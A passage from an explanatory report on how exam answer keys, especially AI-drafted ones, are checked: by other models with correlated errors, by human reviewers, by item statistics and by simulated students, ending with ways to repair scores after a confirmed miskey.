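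A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it also agrees with 95% of right keys, independently of the first. If it independently accepts 40% of wrong keys, the error rate among items that both accept falls from 2.2% to 0.9%. If it accepts 90% of the wrong keys that the first checker missed, the rate falls only to 2.1%.

### How often do models share mistakes?

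Ding's study allows a rough estimate of f. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both were wrong on 14, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, compared with about 5 expected by chance. GPT-4.1 gets about half of these questions wrong, so Sonnet repeated roughly 40% of its mistakes. The estimate comes from a few very hard questions, some of which may have wrong keys.

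Other studies find the same tendency. When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that they did so 60% of the time, as cited by Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. The 2025 study also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models aren't necessarily independent checkers.

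Having models vote doesn't remove the errors they share. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but it was often outvoted.

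Asking one model many times has the same weakness. For Ding's main analysis, 53 people on a graduate computing course each sampled 50 answers per question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. When GPT-4.1-mini reasoned step by step, 28% of its consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller test of newer models, the error rate for consistent answers was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Most course exams are easier than GPQA, so their error rates should be lower, but a model's consistency doesn't prove that its answer is right.

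Zhang and colleagues reanalysed Ding's data to find out why wrong answers agree. On the multiple-choice questions, a steady preference for one wrong option accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement. An attractive distractor will remain the most common answer, however many answers the teacher collects. This is a problem for exams, because a good distractor is meant to attract people who are unsure.

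#### Does a different developer's model help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false statement:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 5% of false statements and their errors are independent, both accept 0.25% of them. With ρ = 0.25, the average the researchers measured for models' answers, both accept 1.4%, almost six times as many.

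The 15 open models tested answered without reasoning and made far more errors than this example assumes. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the statements that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. On simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%.

Pairing models from different families did little to stop both from accepting the same false statement. In one analysis of the models' internal activity, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another analysis, that rate rose slightly. The models' accuracy also mattered, so a checker from another family is no improvement if it makes more errors.

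Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from using another model family, perhaps because their models judged solutions written by other models, and a model may more readily accept reasoning that resembles its own. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, the models all judged the same ready-made statements, which is closer to blind solving. It still makes sense to use a checker from a different family, but that doesn't make the errors independent.

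Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no answer key. If a model accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", it must be wrong about one of them. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their answers. It can't detect an error when a model consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

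Newer models also agree with one another on matters of judgement, more than they agree with people. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 why students had gone wrong in 100 extracts from maths tutoring sessions. Agreement between models, measured by kappa, was 0.76 to 0.78, while their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60. The two human raters' initial agreement was 0.59, so the human answers are open to doubt, but the models' consensus can't replace them. The same may apply to exam questions that ask for the "best" interpretation or the "most appropriate" response.

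### Wrong keys that models found in human-written exams

Despite these shared errors, comparing answer keys with models' answers has exposed mistakes that people missed. *Beyond Accuracy* reports two wrong keys found this way in a high-school statistics exam, even though the 15 models scored only between 55% and 78% overall.

According to one key, a study supported neither type of inference, when it did support an inference about the population. The other key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The remaining questions that nearly all the models missed had correct keys. Some were hard, some depended on images, and others needed a result from an earlier question the models hadn't seen.

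*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) applies a more formal version of this check to 1,500 three-option maths questions written by professors. Eight models answered each question. The researchers calculated the share of models that disagreed with the key and, among those, the share that chose the same other option. If six of the eight disagree and five of those six choose the same option, the two figures are 0.75 and 0.83.

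They also calculated how likely so many disagreements were by chance. If each model were independently right 85% of the time, about their average on the final questions, six or more would miss the same question about once in 4,000 questions. Since models share mistakes, six or more will miss a sound but difficult question more often than this calculation implies. They therefore reviewed every flagged question by hand before correcting or removing any.

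*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger review, covering the 2,500 very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI systems. The researchers had models attempt each question up to eight times and compared their answers with the key. Experts also reviewed the questions and made the final decisions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed unclear questions or faulty explanations, so not all 1,143 had wrong keys.

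After the revision, eight models' average accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. This only partly supports the corrections, because models had helped find the faults and suggest repairs.

When several models choose the same "wrong" option, either the key or the models may be wrong. *SuperGPQA* (2025), another large test for AI systems, treats such questions as highly suspicious and sends them to experts. But according to the paper, models often share an error because they have memorized a wrong explanation from an exercise website.

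These successes probably overstate how well the method works on model-written items. When a professor puts a list in the wrong order, the slip is unrelated to the errors models tend to make, so the models' answers are a fairly independent check. But if a model bases the key on a common misconception, the checking model may have learned the same misconception from similar training data.

### Which items should go to a person?

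If a calculation disagrees with the key, a person should review the conflict first. The key, the formula or the translation into code must be wrong, and nobody should use the item until someone finds out which.

Next, the reviewer should check items on which several models agree on an answer that differs from the key. This check should rely on a source or a calculation, since the number of models that chose an answer doesn't show whether it is correct. If the key is right, the reviewer still needs to determine whether the models' answer is a very good distractor or a second defensible answer.

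A person should also review items for which a checker reports no correct option or more than one, and items on which the models' answers are spread across the options. These patterns often point to an unclear stem or a missing condition. If only one weak model disagrees with the key and stronger models match it, the item can wait. In a high-stakes exam, a person should still review it, because the Colombian results show that the minority is sometimes right.

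Items on which all the models agree also need checking, because an error they all share raises no flag. Reviewing a random sample of these items gives an estimate of how many errors remain, but the sample has to be large. If 2.2% of accepted keys are wrong, as in the illustration, a sample of 100 items has an 11% chance of containing no wrong keys. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, reviewers would need to check about 300 items and find no errors.

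Such a sample may be enough for practice quizzes. But a candidate who deserved to pass a licensing exam can fail because of one or two wrong keys. A qualified person therefore has to check every item whose key was not produced by a proven rule, even if all the models agree on it.

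## What do teachers and expert reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

A human reviewer can judge things that a program can't compute, such as whether a wrong option could be defended as correct or whether the class has covered the topic. But reviewers overlook errors and disagree about what counts as a flaw. They also tend to trust an answer key more after reading an argument for it, so the order in which they see the parts of a question can affect their judgment.

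### Checking a key step by step

Here is a made-up item with the kind of explanation a model might supply.

> Which planet has the most known moons?
>
> A. Earth
> B. Jupiter
> C. Mars
> D. Saturn
>
> Key: B. Jupiter is the largest planet, so its gravity has captured the most moons.

The explanation is plausible, but the answer is Saturn. A careful review takes six steps.

1. Solve the item without seeing the key or the explanation. Cover the options too at first, and try to answer from the stem alone. Abouzeid, Wassef and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots’ Role in Generating Single Best Answer Questions*, call this the "cover test".
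2. Trace the answer to a source. A current list of moons puts Saturn first.
3. Argue for each of the other options, as a student might in an appeal. Jupiter held the record for a few months in early 2023, so a student with a book from that year has a case. Adding a date to the stem fixes this.
4. Check the wording and level. Earth and Mars will tempt nobody, so Uranus and Neptune would be better distractors. The course must also have covered the topic.
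5. Compare the answer with the key, read the explanation, and record the decision, the source and any changes. Repeat the first four steps after an edit, because a new stem or option can introduce a new error.
6. Give a clean copy to a second person, who repeats the review without seeing the first reviewer's notes.

Ulster University's medical school, where Abouzeid and colleagues work, has a similar review process. A trained author writes each question, then a colleague reviews it, followed by an external examiner.

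### Why the key should stay hidden

Anchoring is the tendency to judge things by the first information we receive. A reviewer who starts with "Jupiter" and the sentence about gravity is likely to ask whether Jupiter is a reasonable answer, which it is, while one who hasn't seen the key has to work out which planet has the most moons.

Experiments with AI advice support hiding the answer key from reviewers, although they didn't test exam reviewers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answers. Explanations made people more likely to rely on the answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers that came with source links or a self-contradictory explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so reviewers can't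 depend on contradictions to spot wrong answers.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

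### A short routine for one teacher

A teacher checking a 20-item quiz alone can use a shorter version.

- Ask the model to put the key and explanations in a separate file, then take the quiz without opening it.
- Compare the answers with the key. Look up every item where they differ and every item that was hard to decide.
- For each item, ask whether it matches what the class was taught, whether the key is right, whether exactly one option is correct, and whether all the options make sense.
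- Look through the whole quiz for a favoured letter or a tendency for the correct option to be the longest.
- Note any changes. If the marks count, ask a colleague to take the quiz without the key before students do.

The four questions in the third step come from *An Effectiveness Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). Its researchers gave nine online quiz generators lessons from a course on classroom assessment, then worked in trained pairs to check the 270 items the generators produced. They found that 72 items (27%) had a wrong key, no correct option, or more than one correct option. The answer to one item should have been "student", but the options were maths, reading, science and social studies. The websites of six of the nine tools didn't tell users to review the output.

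ChatGPT-4 wrote 30 questions for Abouzeid and colleagues. The keyed answer was A or B in 21 of them and E in only one, a pattern the fourth step would have caught.

Two studies allow a rough estimate of how long it takes to check a quiz. In *Screening for technical flaws in multiple-choice items* (O'Neill, Mortensen and colleagues, 2019), the five reviewers each spent about six hours on 160 items, or 2.25 minutes per item. They looked only for flaws in form, such as clues to the answer, and did not check the keys. In the Bonn trial, Laupichler and colleagues gave students an hour to answer and rate 40 questions, or 1.5 minutes per question. At these rates, a 20-item quiz would take 30 minutes to solve and 45 minutes to check for form. Looking up doubtful answers takes extra time, but a teacher who knows the subject may solve the items faster.

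### Parallel exams at Franklin University Switzerland

*AI-Assisted Exam Variant Generation* (Burke, 2025) describes a teacher using ChatGPT for two business courses, Quantitative Reasoning and Data Mining. The exams were take-home, so students could easily share answers. Burke wanted about two dozen versions of equal difficulty and used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

The prompts separated features that affect difficulty, such as the method of calculation, from features that shouldn't, such as the company or city. Burke then reviewed the drafts and made four kinds of correction.

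| Draft | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Compare Tesla's volatility "between 2020–2021" | No exact dates or method | Daily prices from 8 September to 8 October 2020, with volatility defined as the standard deviation of daily returns |
| Analyse Airbnb hosts with more than eight apartments in Austin | The data contained almost no such hosts | Hosts with three or more apartments |
| Analyse retail stocks in the 30 days after Black Friday | Some international students might not know the date | Retail stocks in December 2021 |
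| A claim that Tesla's stock reached a record high on a certain date | The model had invented it | Claim removed |

The Airbnb question was clearly worded, and Burke found the problem only by checking the data. A reviewer who just reads such a task can miss that it is impossible.

Burke added the corrections to the prompts, and later drafts needed fewer changes. Average grades didn't differ significantly from the previous year's in either course, but this doesn't show that the versions were equally hard. The prompts let the measure of volatility vary between versions, so one version could ask for standard deviation, which requires only the stock's own prices, and another for beta, which also requires data on the wider market.

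Burke reports that no flaws of these kinds remained in the final exams. But Burke was the only reviewer, so any flaws Burke missed would not be in the record. The tasks were also open-ended, so the case doesn't show how well a teacher finds wrong answer keys in multiple-choice questions.

### How much do expert reviewers agree?

In the Ulster study, seven staff members rated 39 questions from ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Gemini and Bing on scales from 1 to 4. Their average ratings for answer accuracy were high, from 3.49 for Bing to 3.84 for ChatGPT-3.5. But the raters agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.016.

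One likely reason is that most ratings were near the top of the scale, which left few differences to agree on. Still, a low rating from one assessor did almost nothing to predict the others' ratings. A high average from such a panel is therefore weak evidence about any particular question.

O'Neill and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed widely even with a detailed checklist. Five reviewers checked 160 human-written items from Danish medical exams for 19 kinds of flaw. The reviewer who flagged the fewest items flagged 19% of them, and the one who flagged the most flagged 50%. One experienced reviewer found an unfocused question in five items, while another found one in 34. All five reviewers agreed that an item was free of flaws for only 34 of the 160.

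The researchers also calculated how dependable the combined verdict of n reviewers would be, where 1 is perfectly dependable:

0.055 / (0.055 + 0.185 / n)

Real differences between items account for 0.055 of the variation, and differences between reviewers account for 0.185. Reliability is therefore 0.23 with one reviewer and 0.60 with five, and reaching 0.90 takes 31 reviewers. Asking reviewers simpler questions may help. O'Neill and colleagues cite two studies in which three expert reviewers reached 0.89 when they sorted items into five broad categories.

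Başaranoğlu, Akbay and Erdem (2025), in *AI-generated questions for urological competency assessment*, report much better agreement, with a kappa of 0.72. Seven urologists reviewed 300 questions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 and kept the 100 that at least five of them approved. They held two rounds of structured review and met to settle disagreements. If the 0.72 includes ratings from after these discussions, it overstates how well they agreed independently.

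Expert approval didn't guarantee that the questions would separate strong students from weak ones. The 45 approved questions that tested recall had an average discrimination of 0.14, compared with 0.42 for traditional board exam questions. Only 42 students took the approved questions, so the figures are imprecise.

Reviewers can also misjudge difficulty. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor accepted a ChatGPT question only if it seemed to test the same knowledge as one of the instructor's own. But students scored 74% on ChatGPT's questions and 83% on the instructor's.

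### Do labels change the ratings?

The Bonn trial also tested whether students judge a question by its supposed author. Laupichler and colleagues told 145 medical students that a lecturer had written one block of 20 questions and ChatGPT had written the other, but each block contained ten questions from each source.

In one trial, students rated a question's wording slightly lower when the label named ChatGPT, whether a person or a model had written the question. Average ratings for wording ranged only from 5.4 to 5.8 out of 7, and the label's effect was about the same for both kinds of question. The students judged wording and relevance rather than the keys, so the trial doesn't show whether a label makes experts more likely to find a wrong answer, though it might if it makes them more suspicious. But reviewers shouldn't know who wrote each question when the aim is to compare human and model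 questions fairly.

### How many planted errors do experts find?

Reviewers can agree closely and still all miss the same error, so a better test is to plant known errors and count how many they find. Few published studies have done this with wrong answer keys. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which 39 experienced reviewers judged items made or chosen to contain technical or cultural flaws. The reviewers were highly accurate, but they had just had an hour of training, and the flaws may have been obvious.

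In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave PhD-level specialists a similar task, checking claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and four out of five of these were false. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay, but they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. That implies they caught between 51% and 76% of the false ones, depending on how many of the true ones they got right.

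The experts' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which models challenged earlier verdicts and the experts decided which side had the better evidence. The new format may not explain the whole gain, because the experts had seen the claims before and the models improved each round. But a dispute gives the reviewer two opposing arguments to compare, instead of the single argument in an answer key with an explanation. In an exam review, a second model could create similar disputes by solving the questions without seeing the key.

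Experts seem to do moderately well at spotting bad AI ratings. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate teaching videos, then showed them a model's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The participants recorded how far they agreed with each one. Comparing their agreement scores for one planted error and one sound rating would identify the error 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The task favoured the participants because every planted error was at least two points off on a five-point scale and they had already rated the videos themselves.

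An exam team can estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in a review batch and removing them afterwards. The batch needs enough planted errors to give a precise estimate. If reviewers find 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 78%.

### What a second and third reviewer add

If each reviewer independently finds 60% of faults, one reviewer misses 40%, two together miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), and three together miss 6.4%.

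Colleagues often miss the same errors because they use the same textbook or learned the same outdated guideline. All seven urologists in the study by Başaranoğlu and colleagues came from one institution, which the researchers list as a limitation. Reviewers probably also overlook answers missing from a fill-in key.

The last column of this table assumes that a fifth of the faults are invisible to all reviewers and that each reviewer finds 75% of the rest, so each still finds 60% overall.

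| Reviewers | Faults missed if independent | Faults missed with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 20% |

When reviewers tend to miss the same errors, extra reviewers soon catch almost nothing new. Adding someone from another institution, or a model from another developer, may help more than adding a third colleague from the same department.

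The figures also assume that one objection is enough to reject an item. At the same 60% detection rate, three independent reviewers who reject an item only when at least two object would miss 35% of faults, slightly fewer than the 40% one reviewer would miss alone. The urologists' rule required three objections out of seven. Seven independent reviewers would miss 10% of faults under that rule, but only 0.2% if one objection were enough.

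But acting on every objection takes time. In the Danish study, 126 of the 160 items drew an objection from at least one reviewer. A sensible compromise is to investigate every claim that an answer key is wrong, but act on objections about style only when most reviewers agree.

### Does AI still save time after review?

A model can draft a question in seconds, and Kıyak and colleagues' review of medical questions reports time savings of up to 31-fold. But the savings shrink when review and discarded drafts are included. The number of minutes of human time per usable item is

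T = (g + nr) / k

where g is the time a person spends prompting for each draft, n is the number of reviewers, r is the time each spends on a draft, and k is the share of drafts kept.

The share of AI-drafted questions that gets used is often low. Başaranoğlu and colleagues kept a third of their drafts, and the Swiss specialist exam used only 12 of 90. Kim et al. (2025), in *AI-generated MCQs for urology resident examination*, used 60 of 123 GPT-4 questions in a formal exam. In *LLMs in the Classroom*, ChatGPT produced an acceptable counterpart for 24 of the instructor's 32 questions, though many took several attempts.

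A teacher who spends 3.75 minutes checking each draft, as in the estimate above, and keeps half the drafts needs 7.5 minutes of checking per usable question, plus time for prompting and corrections. Writing a good multiple-choice question by hand takes much longer, 20 to 60 minutes by common estimates.

The savings are less certain when a panel reviews the drafts. If seven reviewers spend 2.25 minutes each on a draft and keep a third of the drafts, each usable question takes about 47 minutes of expert time, not counting meetings. Human-written questions also need review, but reviewers may reject fewer of them, as they did with the Swiss exam.

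For every 15 to 20 minutes ChatGPT spent generating exams, Burke spent about twice as long reviewing and correcting them. Burke believes writing the exams by hand would have taken many hours, but did not test this. As the prompts improved, review took less time relative to generation, so a higher share of usable drafts can save time without making the review less thorough.

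## What can students' answers reveal about a wrong key?

A reviewer can examine only the item itself. Once students have answered it, a tester can also see which students chose each option, and a wrong key often produces a recognisable pattern in those choices.

Pretesting means giving test-takers a new item that doesn't count toward their score. A testing company might mix 20 new items with 100 that count and not tell candidates which are which, so that they try equally hard on all of them. If a new item turns out to have a wrong key, the company can correct or discard it before anyone loses a mark. But pretesting is expensive. High-stakes tests go through repeated trials with hundreds or thousands of people, according to *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025). Anyone who sees an item in a trial may also pass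 it on to later candidates.

A lecturer with one class usually can't pretest questions, so the first data come from the exam itself. The same analysis can still reveal a wrong key before marks are released, but by then the key has affected the scores and somebody has to decide how to correct them.

### What a wrong key looks like

One item in the previous section asks which planet has the most known moons. The key is B, Jupiter, but the right answer is D, Saturn. Suppose no reviewer noticed the error, and 200 students answered the item as part of a longer test. The teacher ranks them by their scores on the other items and compares the top 27% with the bottom 27%, 54 students in each group.

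| Option | Top 54 | Bottom 54 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Earth | 1 | 8 | −0.13 |
| B. Jupiter (key) | 8 | 20 | −0.22 |
| C. Mars | 3 | 12 | −0.17 |
| D. Saturn | 42 | 14 | +0.52 |

The last column gives the top-minus-bottom measure of discrimination for every option, not only the key. It is (8 − 20)/54 = −0.22 for Jupiter and (42 − 14)/54 = +0.52 for Saturn. In a sound item, the key has a positive value and the distractors have negative ones. Here the key, Jupiter, has a negative value and Saturn has a positive one, which is what we would expect if Saturn were the correct answer.

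The gap of 8 against 20 is unlikely to be due to chance, because a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time if strong and weak students were equally likely to choose Jupiter. The item also looks very hard, since only 28 of these 108 students earned the mark.

### The same numbers with a correct key

Now suppose the same counts came from a different question: "Averaged over time, which planet is nearest to Earth?" The key is B, Mercury, which is correct, and option D is Venus. Venus comes closer to Earth than any other planet, but it spends long periods on the far side of the Sun, so Mercury is nearer on average. Well-read students may remember Venus as Earth's closest neighbour and choose it, while weaker students guess. A teacher who changed the key to D because of the statistics would introduce an error.

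Careless reading can have a similar effect. Chiavaroli reports in *Negatively-Worded Multiple Choice Questions* that otherwise strong students often miss questions that ask which option is *not* true, because they answer as if the "not" weren't there. Putting "not" in bold or capitals doesn't prevent this. An ambiguous stem or a second correct answer can also produce a low share of correct answers and a negative correlation.

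The table shows a subject expert which item to recheck and which option to examine first. The expert must then check the key against a source or a calculation, as with any other disputed key. In the planet example, a current list of moons would confirm the error in the first item, and an astronomy reference would show that the second item's key is correct.

### Wrong keys that leave little trace

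When a question has two correct options but the key lists only one, the keyed option's discrimination can still look normal. Suppose 27 strong students choose the keyed option and 25 choose the other correct one, while the weak students split 15 and 14. The keyed option then has a discrimination of 0.22, even though nearly half of the strong students lost a mark they had earned. The other option's discrimination is also positive, at 0.20, which is a sign of the problem that a teacher will miss by looking only at the keyed option.

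Discrimination may not reveal a wrong key on a very easy question. Suppose the key to "What is 15% of 80?" is 10 instead of 12. All 54 strong students and 52 of the weak ones choose 12, and a single weak student chooses 10. The key's discrimination is −0.02, too close to zero to attract attention. The error is visible in the share of students marked correct, which is almost zero even though the question is very easy.

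The hardest errors to detect in a key are those that strong students also make. If a class learned from a 2019 textbook that the European Union has 28 members, the students who studied most will give that outdated answer. If the key is also 28, the item will show normal difficulty and good discrimination. The statistics measure whether results on an item are consistent with results on the rest of the test, so they won't reveal the error. The same could happen if students revise with the chatbot that wrote the exam.

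Difficult items can also escape. Stahl and Applegate (2013), in *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT*, simulated a computer-adaptive exam, which chooses items to suit each candidate's estimated ability. Because the candidates who see a given item are similar in ability, the usual statistics are less informative. The researchers ran the exam ten times with 1,200 simulated candidates and eight miskeyed items, and flagged an item only if it met three conditions:

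- no more than 20% of candidates got it right
- it was much harder than its stored difficulty
- even the ablest candidates had an estimated chance of 40% or less of getting it right.

This rule caught the miskeyed items in 68 of 80 cases, with no false alarms in 14,640 checks of sound items. Of the 12 misses, seven involved the hardest miskeyed item. A wrong key changes the results less when few candidates know the answer. The absence of false alarms is a best case, because the simulated candidates had no misconceptions and never misread a stem.

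### A class of 25

With 25 students, the standard error of an item's correlation with the rest of the test is about 1/√24, or 0.2. If a 40-item exam has no wrong keys and every item has a true correlation of 0.2, about six items will show a negative correlation by chance. A miskeyed item with a true correlation of −0.2 has roughly a one-in-six chance of showing a positive one. With 200 students, the standard error falls to 0.07, and only about one in 11 of these correctly keyed exams would have an item with a negative correlation.

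A teacher with a small class therefore shouldn't change a key or delete an item based on these figures. A more useful check is to list what the five best students chose on each item and recheck the key wherever three or more of them chose the same other option. When the teacher returns the tests, students can argue for the answers they lost marks on. If an item stays the same from year to year, the teacher can also combine results from several classes.

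### Using AI models as the test-takers

Researchers now use the same statistics to find faulty questions in benchmarks, the large question sets that test AI systems. Language models take these tests, so answers are easy to collect. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which generally stronger models did only as well as weaker ones, or worse. They applied three statistics to nine benchmarks and had experts inspect the flagged questions. At best, 84% of the flagged questions had clear flaws. But in a set of 997 school maths problems, earlier reviewers had marked 88 as invalid, and no single statistic found all 88.

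Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, compare items in pairs. They assume that success on one item should never make success on the other less likely, and calculate how much of the variation in one item's results they can predict from the other on that basis. If success on one tends to go with failure on the other, they give the figure a minus sign. An item's score is the average of these figures across all its pairs, and reviewers check the lowest-scoring items first.

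The researchers tried the method on three AI benchmarks and two tests taken by people, including a pilot of 20 high-school science questions with 106 students. It ranked bad items above good ones at least as well as a wide range of established statistics. It can't distinguish a wrong key from faulty marking, an ambiguous stem or an off-topic question, so an expert still has to work out what went wrong.

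### Can simulated students replace real ones?

Finding a fault in an item is easier than predicting how a class will respond to it. Simulated students could replace pretesting only if they found the same items hard as real students do and chose the same wrong answers.

Säuberli and colleagues tested this with 18 open models and 1,053 multiple-choice items that people had already answered. The items covered reading, US history and economics from NAEP, a national American school assessment, and English reading from Cambridge exams for language learners. The researchers treated the probability a model gave each option as the share of students who would choose it. Large models were far too confident, so the researchers spread the models' probabilities more evenly across the options to fit the students' answers as closely as possible. They fitted and evaluated the probabilities on the same items,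 so the results are a best case.

The correlation between a model's confidence in the right answer and the share of people who chose it was highest on the easiest Cambridge items, at 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. In some sets of fourth-grade history items, several models were more confident on the questions that pupils found harder. The models were worse at predicting the share of people who chose each distractor, and only a few very large models, and only on the easiest Cambridge items, clearly beat a rule that gave every distractor the same share. Säuberli and colleagues conclude that such models shouldn't stand in for people in a pilot study.

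Newer work has predicted question difficulty better. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had open models role-play whole classes on 631 NAEP maths items. Each simulated class was 25% below basic level, 35% basic, 25% proficient and 15% advanced. The best correlations with real success rates were 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. Asking the models directly how many students would succeed gave poor estimates.

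Acquaye and colleagues found that models that were weaker at maths often simulated students better, perhaps because strong models find it hard to make realistic mistakes. Gemma 2 9B solved 72% of the items, and its simulated classes reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.74. But the pattern wasn't consistent, as Llama 3 8B solved 81% and reached only 0.42 to 0.44, less than Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 93%. An exam team would need real students' results to find out which model suits its exam. NAEP publishes these items along with pupils' results, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

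The difficulty of medical exam items has been harder to predict. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) used items from the American licensing exams for doctors and physician assistants. Its best single method was to ask a model which of two items would be harder, compare each item with about 40 others, and rank the items from the results. The most accurate model, Gemma 4 31B, picked the harder item about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

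These comparisons, combined with simple features such as question length and with models' own attempts at the items, reached a correlation of 0.45 with real difficulty for doctors' items. For physician assistants' items, the best combination reached 0.49. A single direct rating from Claude Opus 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, did about equally well, at 0.44 and 0.49 respectively. Adding the simulated examinees to the comparisons helped so little that the gain could be due to chance.

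A correlation of 0.45 is clearly higher than the 0.25 that won a 2024 competition with the same doctors' items, but the predictions are still far too imprecise to replace measured difficulty. Predicting the average difficulty for every item gives a typical error of 0.311 on the competition's scale, and the new method reduces that only to 0.28. It could help a testing company decide which items to pretest first. The open models also run on a company's own computers, so the company doesn't have to send secret items to anyone else.

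Discrimination matters more for finding wrong keys, and models predict it poorly. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 42 models, including GPT-5.5, on 793 Cambridge reading items. They gave each model four prompts, three of which told it to act as a weak, average or strong candidate. When they asked directly for an item's discrimination, the median correlation between the models' answers and the real values was 0.01 among items of the same language level. The best of the 168 model-prompt combinations reached 0.17.

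Analysing the answers of all 168 combinations as if they came from one class of test-takers raised the correlation to 0.23. That came mostly from differences between the models, possibly in ability, design or training data. The role-play barely worked, as only eight of the 42 models scored lowest when playing weak candidates and highest when playing strong ones, and the average gap between the two roles was about half a percentage point.

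The simulated class predicted which distractors would be popular with some success, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was only 0.09 for whether a distractor attracts weaker or stronger students, which is the information that showed Jupiter was a wrong key in the worked example. Simulated students may also share the misconception of the model that wrote the key, in which case they will choose the keyed option and the item will look sound.

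These results don't rule out simulation as a filter. If reviewers checked the 20% of Cambridge items with the lowest predicted discrimination, they would find 41% of those that actually discriminated poorly, about twice as many as in a random sample of the same size. But they would miss most of them, so Chen, Li and colleagues regard simulation as a supplement to human pretesting.

### Repairing the scores

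When an expert confirms a fault after the exam, there are four common repairs. Suppose the moon question is the last item on a ten-item test with a pass mark of 60%. Ana, Ben and Chloe each got five of the other nine items right. On the moon question, Ana chose Saturn, Ben chose Jupiter and Chloe chose Mars.

| Repair | Ana (Saturn) | Ben (Jupiter) | Chloe (Mars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the key stays Jupiter | 5/10, fails | 6/10, passes | 5/10, fails |
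| Change the key to Saturn | 6/10, passes | 5/10, fails | 5/10, fails |
| Accept both answers | 6/10, passes | 6/10, passes | 5/10, fails |
| Drop the item | 5/9, fails | 5/9, fails | 5/9, fails |
| Give everyone the mark | 6/10, passes | 6/10, passes | 6/10, passes |

When exactly one option is right, changing the key is the fairest fix because only students who knew the answer get the mark. It is also the hardest fix to make after results are public, because a student who had already passed can end up failing.

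Accepting both answers makes sense when an item has two defensible options. Here it might be right for a class whose book dates from the short period in 2023 when Jupiter held the record. For any other class, the key would go from wrong to over-inclusive, and Ben would pass with a false answer.

If no option is defensible, or the stem is too unclear to answer, examiners can either drop the item or give everyone the mark. Both treat all three students alike, so Ana loses any advantage she earned by knowing about Saturn. If the pass mark is a fixed percentage, dropping the item can make passing harder, because a student then needs six correct answers out of nine instead of six out of ten. Examiners who drop items, as California's bar examiners did in 2025, therefore also have to reconsider the pass mark. Giving everyone the mark makes passing easier, so people who would have failed a sound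 exam can pass. Neither repair makes up for the time students spent on a question they couldn't answer.

### Public challenges to answer keys in India

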